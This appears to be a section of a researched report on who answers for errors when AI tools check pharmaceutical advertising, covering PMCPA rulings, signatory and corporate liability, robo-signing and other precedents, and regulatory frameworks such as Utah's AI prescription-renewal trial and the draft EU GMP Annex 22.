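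The Panel ruled that both companies had brought discredit on the industry. The Appeal Board publicly reprimanded them for "a lamentable lack of concern for patient safety" and ordered more audits. The ABPI Board considered expelling Astellas UK and extended its existing suspension to the two-year maximum. By April 2019 each company had undergone six audits, and the MHRA had begun reviewing Astellas's new advertising before use. Astellas was already in trouble over other cases, so a company with a clean record could expect lighter treatment for the same omission.

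The usual consequences are much milder. According to the PMCPA's report for 2025, a company in breach must undertake to stop using the material and to take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. It also pays an administrative charge based on the number of matters ruled in breach. pharmaphorum's *Moderna’s missteps spotlight PMCPA’s role in upholding pharma ethics* reports that Moderna, which had not appealed, had to pay £5,000, plus a further sum for breaching Clause 2, which covers discrediting the industry. The PMCPA advertises Clause 2 breaches in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, and the company contributes to the cost.

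The Appeal Board can impose additional sanctions. It can require an audit, a corrective statement or the recovery of material already sent out, and can issue a public reprimand. It can also report the company to the ABPI Board, which may suspend or expel it. The Appeal Board seldom uses these powers. By the end of May 2026, the PMCPA had found a breach in 287 cases arising from complaints received from 2022 to 2025, and the Appeal Board had imposed additional sanctions in four. It had reported no company to the ABPI Board, although 28 of the 2025 cases were still open.

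A company can also leave self-regulation. PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Theramex HQ UK Ltd* (2026) describes how Theramex failed for several years to keep prescribing information up to date for two product ranges. In January 2026, shortly before it was due to report its progress to the Appeal Board, the company withdrew from self-regulation. The Appeal Board reprimanded it anyway and ordered an audit, which Theramex must undergo only if it asks to rejoin. The MHRA is now fully responsible for regulating it. Theramex presented the move as a way to concentrate its resources on ethical and compliant behaviour, according to Fierce Pharma's *Theramex exits self-regulatory body after ‘systemic’ compliance failures*.

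### What the certification rulings look at

The PMCPA could also rule that the company had failed to certify the leaflet properly. Its published rulings give little indication of how closely it would check whether the signatory had read what they signed, because many certification cases involve material that had no valid certificate.

PMCPA (2026) reports that Pierre Fabre admitted that an uncertified promotional video for a cancer medicine had reached UK health professionals by email. In PMCPA's *CASE/0732/09/25 COMPLAINANT/CHIEF EXECUTIVE v ASTRAZENECA* (2026), the uncertified material was an independent organisation's LinkedIn post, and the complainant said several AstraZeneca employees had interacted with it. The question in such cases is whether a certificate existed, so nobody has to ask how carefully a signatory read the material.

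The PMCPA Panel made its strongest statement about certification in *CASE AUTH/3466/2/21 COMPLAINANT v LUNDBECK*, where it said that a robust certification procedure underpinned self-regulation. The case concerned a UK website that Lundbeck had certified as a single item in 2018. In January 2021 the company meant to take the whole site down but removed only the home page. The Panel ruled that this had changed the site's final form, so the remaining pages needed a new certificate, and found that Lundbeck had failed to maintain high standards.

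(The breach was of Clause 14.3 of an earlier Code, which covered non-promotional material such as this website. The equivalent rule is now in Clause 8.3.)

The Lundbeck ruling is strict, but it concerns procedure. The Panel did not criticise anyone's reading of the remaining pages, which had not changed since the signatory approved them. It would presumably treat a certificate signed without reading the material at least as seriously, since that defeats the purpose of the procedure, but it did not have to decide that question.

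PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/2618/7/13 ASTRAZENECA v CHIESI* concerned a leaflet for the asthma inhaler Fostair. After electronic approval, a product manager changed "extra fine" to capitals. The signatories then certified a printout of the old version, wrongly assuming that nothing had changed since the approval. Some of the printout's pages were also the wrong size, which the Panel thought should have been "abundantly clear" to each signatory. It thought this raised concerns about their competence, since each had certified that they had examined the final form.

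Even so, the Panel took action against Chiesi, not the signatories. The Appeal Board reprimanded the company for giving the PMCPA inaccurate information, including the wrong version of the leaflet, and ordered an audit. The signatories may well have read the printout carefully, but they certified the wrong document, a mistake that even a careful reader can make.

Searches of the PMCPA's published cases found no ruling that depended on a signatory not having read the material, though they did not cover the whole archive. Such rulings are likely to be rare because the complainant has to prove the case, and a certificate signed without reading the material looks the same as any other. Employees are most likely to know, but in 2025 only two of the 100 cases the PMCPA took forward came from current or former employees and contractors, down from 23 of 130 in 2023. Some employees may describe themselves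 as something else when they complain. Lundbeck suspected that its complainant, who claimed to be a health professional, had once worked for it.

Under a pilot policy that began in June 2025, the PMCPA normally declines complaints about material last used more than two years ago. An auditor who finds that a signatory certified such material without reading it might therefore be able to report it only to the company's own management or the MHRA.

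The Panel can still uncover a problem by asking questions. PMCPA's *CASE/0689/08/25 PFIZER v SANOFI* (2026) concerned a complaint about two press articles and two social media posts. According to PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Sanofi*, the company had implied that its approval of one article also covered the LinkedIn posts, and the true position on certification became clear only after further enquiries. Sanofi is due to bring an outside audit report to the Appeal Board on 15 October 2026, when the Board will consider further sanctions. A company would take a similar risk if it told the Panel that a doctor had examined a leaflet when its signatory had not read it.

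### The signatory

The PMCPA does not fine or suspend signatories, but they are registered professionals, and their regulators can. In *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council (GMC) expects UK doctors to take reasonable steps to check that the information they give is accurate. The General Pharmaceutical Council expects pharmacists to act with honesty and integrity. These duties apply to work in industry as well as to treating patients, and in serious cases either regulator's process can end in loss of registration.

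A tribunal would probably care a good deal about what the signatory knew. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court set out a test of dishonesty that professional tribunals also apply. They first establish what the person actually knew or believed, then ask whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest. The signatory who never opened the blood-pressure leaflet knew that "I have examined" was untrue.

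A signatory who read the whole leaflet and relied on the AI tool to compare it with the label is in a much better position than one who signed without reading it. They examined the leaflet and may have honestly believed it was complete. A regulator could still question their competence, especially if the signatory knew that nobody had tested the tool, but that would be a charge of carelessness rather than dishonesty. A signatory who skimmed the pages and believed that this counted as an examination falls between these two cases.

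Criminal liability is less likely. Part 14 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 makes it an offence to publish advertising that breaches its requirements, including the requirement not to mislead, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison. The company publishes the leaflet, so it would be the obvious defendant. A director, manager, secretary or similar officer can also be liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

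Most signatories would probably fall outside that group. In *R v Boal* (1992), a fire-safety case about a bookshop, the Court of Appeal held that similar wording covered people with real authority over the company's affairs, not everyone with "manager" in their job title. A medical director who certifies leaflets might qualify, while a pharmacist employed to review them probably would not. The MHRA normally resolves advertising complaints by getting the company to amend or withdraw the material, so prosecuting anyone over a leaflet would be unusual.

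The more immediate threat to the signatory is their employer. A company facing a Clause 2 ruling will want to know who signed, and it can discipline or dismiss a signatory who admits to not having read the item. Companies do this in private, so the PMCPA's rulings don't show how often it happens.

### The signatory's manager

The manager may have done more than the signatory to cause the omission. If she gave one signatory 41 items a week and ten hours to read them, anyone in that job would probably have skimmed. Under the Code, a senior employee is responsible for compliance, but the PMCPA's sanctions still apply to the company. PMCPA (2018) describes a case in which the Panel was extremely concerned about the conduct of senior employees at PharmaMar and the company's lack of certification procedures, and reported the company to the Appeal Board.

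In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine allows courts to convict an executive of a misdemeanour under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act without proof that the executive took part in the violation or knew of it.

The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Another inspection a few months later found improved conditions but still some evidence of rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the court fined him $250.

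The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His job title alone was not enough to convict him, and delegating the work to people he trusted did not excuse him. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

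Prosecutors have used the doctrine for drug promotion. In 2007 three Purdue executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding because the company's staff had marketed OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as less addictive than other pain medicines. The executives did not admit to knowing about it, but they received probation and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), an appeals court accepted that the government could bar them but sent the case back because the government had not adequately explained the length of the ban.

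In an American version of the leaflet case, omitting the throat-swelling warning could make the tablet misbranded. A vice president who had replaced the company's human reviewers with AI could not easily claim she was powerless to prevent the omission, since she could have kept the reviewers, tested the tool or delayed the leaflet. Her best argument might be that even an exceptionally careful company would have missed the error, but that would be hard to maintain when the warning was printed in the company's own label.

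The doctrine applies only when the Act has been violated, and it does not reach a junior reviewer with no authority over the process. Prosecutors rarely use it, and they tend to choose cases with serious harm or a history of ignored problems. Some judges have resisted reading *Park* as imposing liability without fault. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, but one judge in the majority wrote separately that the doctrine required negligence. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging criminal enforcement of regulatory offences that require no guilty knowledge, which makes a prosecution over one leaflet even less likely.

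### The AI vendor

Neither the PMCPA nor the FDA is likely to pursue the supplier of the checking tool. A company keeps its responsibilities under the Code whether it uses an agency or an AI tool. The FDA likewise addressed its letter about unreviewed AI-generated documents to Purolea and took no action against whoever supplied the AI agents.

The company could sue the vendor for breach of contract, but software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. They also usually exclude indirect losses such as damage to reputation. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court strike out an unreasonable limit in some contracts between businesses, but a drug company with its own lawyers would struggle to persuade a court that it needed this protection.

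Proving that the tool was defective may be harder still. If the vendor had promised that the tool would find 95% of errors, one missed warning would be consistent with that promise. The company would have to show that the tool fell short of that rate across many items, which would require a record of the errors it missed as well as those it found. One missed warning would be much stronger evidence if the vendor had specifically promised that the tool would compare every warning in the label with the leaflet.

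One American case suggests that vendors may not always be so well protected. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed part of the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. The theory depends on the wording of employment discrimination law, so it does not transfer directly to medicine advertising. But a vendor whose product clears claims without a human reviewer looks more like an agent than one whose product only flags problems. American drug law also forbids "causing" misbranding, which might cover such a vendor, though that would be a new use of the law.

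### When thousands of approvals go unread

Two episodes from other industries show who suffers when people routinely approve documents without reading them. In the first, American mortgage companies filed sworn statements in court to repossess homes. The signer had to swear to personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in a December 2009 deposition that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That is roughly one a minute if he did nothing else during working hours. In a second deposition, for a Maine case in June 2010, he said he checked some figures but did not read the whole statement or look at its attachments.

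The practice became known as robo-signing after GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. In the Maine case, *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), the courts found that Stephan's sworn statement was made in bad faith, so the lender that had used it, rather than Stephan, had to pay the homeowner's legal costs.

In April 2011, federal banking regulators published the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, which covered 14 mortgage companies. They found that staff had sworn to facts they had not checked, although the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments. The sworn statements were therefore false about the checking even where they were right about the debt. In the same way, a certificate that someone has examined a leaflet is false if nobody did, even if the leaflet has no errors. The regulators did not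 treat the accuracy of the debts as an excuse, and they issued enforcement orders against all 14 companies.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, covering robo-signing and many other abuses. The best-known prison sentence went to Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, a document-processing company where employees signed other people's names. She received five years in 2013 for organising the forgery, which is much more serious than signing one's own name without reading the document.

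The second episode involved doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) draws on the company's internal records. A computer system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

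Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is hard to reconcile with any individual medical judgement, but if the matching rules were sound, many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' plans.

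In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the federal court dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. The patients' insurance plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the court was not persuaded that a doctor's sign-off on a computer's decision, as the patients described it, satisfied that wording. The court considered only the patients' allegations, so it did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. The defendants were Cigna companies, not the individual doctors.

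A similar argument would apply to Clause 8, which also reserves the decision to a particular kind of professional.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, would expect the signatory to fare worse than these cases suggest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisation behind it.

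One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the plant's design had given them misleading information.

In the leaflet example, the AI tool's pass mark plays the role of the misleading light. The signatory did not choose the tool, cannot see how it works and may not know how often it misses warnings. When the omission is discovered, the certificate names the signatory but not the tool.

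It seems largely right to hold a signatory responsible for certifying a leaflet unread, because they made a false statement that they could have avoided making. They knew better than anyone whether they had opened the file. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to act within minutes, they could also have refused to sign and let the leaflet wait until the following week. The argument is much weaker when the signatory read the leaflet carefully but the tool wrongly reported that every warning was present.

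Refusing is also riskier for the signatory than the reply implies. Turning down one leaflet means, at worst, losing an argument with the marketing team, but a signatory who refuses 20 a week because there is no time to read them is challenging how the company runs the department, and can be replaced. Employees who worked with nH Predict reportedly risked their jobs by departing from its predictions.

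A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how both arguments can be right. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Watching the road was her one task, but the job made it likely that she would fail at it. Investigators blamed her inattention and also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

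UK advertising rulings have held companies responsible for the actions and errors of individual employees. Chiesi told the PMCPA that a product manager had acted alone in breach of its procedures, but the Panel rejected this explanation, partly because other employees had been copied into the emails. According to Fierce Pharma's *Novartis slammed for discrediting industry*, Novartis blamed human error for outdated safety information about its medicine Entresto, but the Panel did not think this made the matter less serious. In PMCPA's *CASE/0330/10/24 COMPLAINANT v ASTRAZENECA* (2025), one employee's "like" on LinkedIn put the company in breach of several clauses, including one on the conduct of its personnel.

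So Elish's argument does not describe how the PMCPA assigns responsibility, and *Park* also places it on people with authority. The argument may still describe what happens inside the company afterwards. Chiesi and Novartis both tried to explain a failure of their systems as somebody's mistake, and a company using AI could likewise blame the signatory for not catching what the tool missed. The Panel would probably still rule against the company, but the signatory could lose their job, and a referral to the GMC would concern only the signatory.

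## Where do regulators already accept a machine's check without a human reading each item?

Regulators in several fields already let a machine clear items without a person examining them. Hospital laboratories release most routine blood results this way, and American clinics can screen patients for diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the eye photographs. In these cases, regulators rely on evidence of how well the system performs instead of having a person read every item. None of these precedents concerns advertising, and only the newest, a Utah trial of prescription renewals, uses generative AI.

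| System | What the machine decides | What no person checks | Who answers for an error | What brings a person back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory autoverification | Whether a test result can go to the patient's doctor | Most results | The laboratory and its director | A result that breaks a rule, or a fault in the system |
| Cervical smear sorting | Whether a slide needs a human reader | Up to 25% of slides | The laboratory | A suspicious slide, or one the machine can't process |
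| Diabetic eye screening | Whether a patient needs an eye specialist | Negative results | Largely the developer | A positive result or a poor photograph |
| Qualified aviation tools | Whether aircraft software passes a particular check | The tool's output for that check | The company seeking approval | A change to the tool or its use |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Whether to renew a prescription | Nothing in the first phase, 90–95% of renewals in the third | The AI company, with a physician's name on each order | A risk the system detects, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |

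### Blood results that nobody reads

Suppose a laboratory analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample. Before the result goes to the doctor, software checks that the analyser reported no fault and that the value is within its measuring range. It also checks for burst red cells, which leak potassium and raise the reading, and compares the value with the patient's last result. If the result passes every check, the software releases it within seconds. Otherwise a technologist looks at it.

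*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes how one American laboratory increased the share of results it released without a human reading each one from 40% to 99.5%. This took 13 years, as staff kept adding and refining rules. One rule catches results in which albumin, a single protein, exceeds the total protein in the blood. That is impossible, and usually means the sample contained a bubble or too little blood.

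The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many laboratories, expects the laboratory director to approve autoverification. Staff must test the rules before use and after relevant changes, and must be able to suspend automatic release quickly if something goes wrong. Under federal regulations, the director remains responsible for duties he or she delegates.

So the director, a named professional, is responsible for results he or she has never seen. The director approves the system and its rules, whereas a UK signatory certifies each leaflet. This is honest because nobody claims the director examined each result.

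### Slides and photographs

A cervical smear is harder to check by rule, because a slide may hold only a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones. In 1998 the FDA approved a machine called AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, for the first reading of these slides. It scores each slide for signs of abnormality, and the laboratory may file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, without anyone reading them. The machine also selects at least 15% for a second human reading.

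The main evidence was a trial of about 25,000 slides. *The AutoPap System for Primary Screening in Cervical Cytology* (Wilbur and colleagues, 1998) found that laboratories detected a larger share of abnormal slides with the machine than in their usual practice.

A later English trial was less favourable. Kitchener and colleagues (2011), in *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, found that automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive to significant precancerous changes than manual reading, and did not recommend it for primary screening. However, they considered the machine's "no further review" category very reliable, so much of the lost sensitivity probably came from slides that people did read, looking at the parts the machine selected. A company that shows its reviewers only the passages an AI system has flagged might have the same problem.

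In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another screening in 12 months, or reports that the photographs are too poor to use. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only photographs taken with a particular camera.

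In the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) compared the software's results for 819 patients with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with significant disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The minimum targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The FDA accepted a system that missed about one case in eight. Many of the patients it was meant for were not getting regular eye examinations, so without the software they would often not have been checked.

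The FDA has since cleared two rival systems, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Scotland, the national screening programme has used software for more than a decade to remove photographs with no sign of disease before human graders see the rest.

The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept responsibility for its failures and carry suitable insurance. The company behind IDx-DR has said that it does. The supplier of an AI checking tool would normally offer a drug company much less, under a software contract that caps the supplier's liability.

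### When a checking tool needs its own approval

Aviation has the most precise rules on replacing a human check with software. DO-178C is the main standard for showing that software on board an aircraft is safe enough, and the American and European aviation authorities both accept it. It lets a company use a tool to remove, reduce or automate a required step without anyone verifying the output, but only if the company "qualifies" the tool by proving that it can be trusted for a stated use. A tool needs no qualification if an engineer still verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool.

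The amount of evidence depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. The table applies the aviation categories to the blood-pressure leaflet.

| Aviation category | Evidence required | Equivalent for the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could introduce an error | The most, rising with the danger of a failure in flight | AI writes the leaflet |
| The tool checks the software and could miss an error | The least: tests showing that it meets its stated requirements where the company will use it | AI compares the doses with the label |
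| The tool checks the software, and the company also uses its result to justify dropping a different check | More than for an ordinary checking tool, if the software is highly safety-critical | AI confirms that each quotation is in the trial paper, so the medical reviewer no longer assesses the trial |

A drug company could easily slip from the second row into the third. It might thoroughly test how well a program finds quotations, see that it rarely makes a mistake, and let the medical reviewer stop opening the papers. But the reviewer was also judging whether the trial was any good, and the company never tested whether the program could do that.

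The company seeking approval for the aircraft software must justify its use of the tool, even if it bought the tool. Qualification applies to a particular use, so the company must assess any change to the tool or its surroundings and may have to repeat some of the qualification work. By this standard, Moderna's pre-review agents would not need qualification as long as its reviewers still check everything, but a product that resolves clear-cut claims by itself, as causaLens describes its own, would need it.

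### Prescription renewals in Utah

The Utah trial is the most relevant to signatures because every order carries a physician's name, even when no physician has read it. In the trial, Doctronic, a health technology company, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

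The patient verifies their identity and photographs the old prescription label or bottle, and the system searches a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers satisfy its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; otherwise it refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

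Under the agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, so good results with blood-pressure tablets no longer count towards antidepressants. The office must also approve the move to the next phase.

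The monthly sample can reveal that a system has started to go wrong, but it is poor at catching individual mistakes. If the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and two are wrong, a random 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. If 50 are wrong, the sample would include about five, and the physicians would probably notice.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

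Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% agreement rate, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on the programme. The figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the rate but never lower it. Complete agreement would still be an unreasonable target. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

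The Doctronic agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. For newer trials in which AI also diagnoses the patient, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a minimum of 95%, along with no missed "hard stops", the conditions under which the system must refuse to continue. Doctronic's system would meet the 95% minimum if its agreement rate is taken as 97%, but not if it is taken as 91%.

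The newer trials also have clearer rules for returning to human review. A severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses the autonomous service, and physicians must go back to reviewing every case. The original Doctronic agreement had no automatic return to full review, although the state could end the agreement at any time. The first of the newer trials, run by Nolla Health, began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check at least 10% a month.

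It is unclear how many prescriptions Doctronic has renewed without prior human review. Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch. In October, the public radio station KUER reported 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, and Nonalgorithmic repeats these figures. "Completed" may include renewals that a physician approved first. Utah is therefore good evidence that a government will authorise generative AI to approve items without prior human review, but still weak evidence that this is safe.

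The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected. In April it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians review every renewal in the first phase. The state kept the programme and set up a working group with the board. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system had found potential weaknesses.

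### A name on the order

In the agreement, Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public answers, in which it describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched".

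Patients can still sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must carry malpractice insurance covering the AI or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state's presentation to the medical board lists changes to the terms and conditions to clarify liability.

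A UK signatory who certified a leaflet that only an AI system had checked would have no such protection. Utah dealt with this before the trial began by changing what the state would expect of the named person. A British company cannot make that change by itself, however capable its software is.

### The European draft that excludes language models

The clearest refusal to accept a machine's check without human review is in medicine manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add rules on AI to the European guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) and to the guide used by PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft covers AI in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

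For critical uses, the draft would allow only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models by name. Manufacturers could use them for less critical work, as long as qualified staff remained responsible for ensuring the output was suitable.

The draft rejects certain models but accepts machine decisions in principle. For example, a manufacturer could let a trained image classifier accept or reject vials if it had defined the task, tested the model on independent data and met its targets. Under the draft, models that have had less testing need more human review. If the manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because it only advises a human operator, staff may have to review every output. The manufacturer must then monitor the operator's performance as it would in any other manual process.

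The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performed. Few drug companies could meet this requirement for MLR review. Aithena's average for human reviewers would not be enough, because a company's own reviewers may do much better or worse.

When a model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it output "undecided". If the model, the surrounding system or the process changes, the manufacturer should decide whether to retest, and must justify a decision not to.

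The exclusion of language models may not last. The European Medicines Agency counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion after respondents supported the use of generative AI, and that it planned a workshop on the subject for the summer of 2026. It also reports that many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of banning a technology. The text still appeared to be a draft on 19 October, when the software company IntuitionLabs updated its guide, *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

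Removing the ban on generative AI might change little, because language models fit the draft's other requirements badly (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). A manufacturer usually doesn't know what text a model was trained on, so it cannot prove that the test material was new to the model. The model's explanation of an answer may not match how it reached that answer, and its internal probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

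The first of these problems is easier to solve in advertising than Drapeau's general point suggests. A company can test the model on unpublished leaflets containing errors that its staff have just invented. The other two problems are harder to solve, and they are good reasons to judge a model by its results rather than its account of itself.

### Would medicine advertising qualify?

Each accepted system does a narrow task whose correct answer can be established independently, and someone has measured or tested how well it performs. The approved version stays fixed until the responsible people have assessed any change. Difficult cases go to a person, and someone is accountable for mistakes. Utah's system meets these conditions less fully than the others, because the state has published little about actual errors and left some doubt about liability.

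The table applies the conditions to two parts of reviewing the blood-pressure leaflet.

| Condition | Matching prescribing information to the label | Judging whether the whole leaflet is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes: two documents and a list of required items | No: any word, picture or colour may matter |
| Known right answer | Usually, though an omission can be disputed | Often not |
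| Measured error rate | Achievable, but the company would have to do the measuring | Difficult without agreed verdicts to test against |
| Fixed version | Yes, if the company controls updates | Yes, on the same condition |
| Fallback | A reviewer handles mismatches and unreadable files | A reviewer would have to look at nearly every leaflet |
| Liable party | The company | The company |

A company can freeze the software and accept liability for any task, but whether an ad is fair would still be a broad question without an agreed answer. The FDA's letters on Zyrtec and Ozempic, for example, are hard to reconcile.

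Matching the label is a much better candidate for automated checking, but even here the company should divide the work. Software can confirm that the prescribing information gives the right dose and lists every warning the company requires. Deciding which warnings may be left out takes judgement, as in the AGB Pharma case. A sensible design would have people decide once, for each medicine, what the prescribing information must contain. Software would then compare every leaflet with that approved list, and the same people would review the list again if the label changed.

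Several other checks on the leaflet also meet the conditions. They include whether the tablet has been available for less than 12 months, which depends on dates, and whether the 30% reduction in strokes appears with the absolute figures, which depends on what is on the page. Checking the 12 mmHg claim against the trial paper is less likely to qualify. It usually has a right answer, but the language model in *Beyond fabrication* probably missed too many errors of this kind to satisfy a regulator that asked for measured performance.

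Advertising also lacks a safeguard found in several of the precedents, a later chance to catch the machine's error. A doctor who receives an implausible potassium result can repeat the test, a patient whose eye disease the software missed should be screened again in a year, and a Utah pharmacist can question a renewal. Someone reading a leaflet can't easily tell that a warning is missing. The harm is less direct, because a doctor may consult the label before prescribing, but the error can stay in use for months and reach thousands of readers.

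### Are language models too different?

Most of the older systems are easier to trust than a language model. A pathologist can read the rules that release a potassium result and predict what they will do with any value. Traditional aviation tools have a written specification, and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, let companies qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input. A language model may pass a leaflet once and flag the same leaflet later. It can also fail on a small change of wording that nobody tested, and its supplier may replace it with a new version.

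These differences matter, but the FDA relied on a trial of how often the eye-screening system was right and did not require readable rules. The system used neural networks to find signs of disease. Regulators also don't know exactly how a human reviewer reaches a decision. If a language model finds more errors in material like the company's own than the reviewers it replaces, it seems unreasonable to reject it only because how it works is hard to understand.

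The argument from performance has limits, however. The eye trial supported the software's use with a specified camera and a defined group of patients. A company that tests a model on printed leaflets has learned little about how it handles videos. The model may also be inconsistent, but the company can measure this by running the same test leaflets many times and counting the errors that the model misses on some runs. Updates are a harder problem. Mello warned about "scope creep" in Utah, where a vendor might significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it received at first. A drug company would need a contract that let it keep the tested version until it had checked the new one.

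A company can avoid much of the difficulty with the prescribing information by giving the language model less to do. The model could find the relevant passages in an awkwardly formatted file, and an ordinary program could then compare the doses and warnings with the approved list. If the model failed to find a required passage, the program would hold the leaflet for a person to check. The model could still cause an error by selecting the wrong passage, so the company would have to test the model and the program together.

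No similar division is available for fairness, and performance can replace an explanation only if somebody can say which answers were right.

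## What would an auditor need before relying on an AI check?

Before relying on an AI check, an auditor would need to know how often it misses each serious type of error, and whether it ran properly on the leaflets the company sent out. A drug company could collect this evidence today, but it would need hundreds of test errors of each type. No rule on medicine advertising explains how to collect it, so the most useful standards come from other parts of drug regulation and from financial auditing.

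### Who audits promotional review

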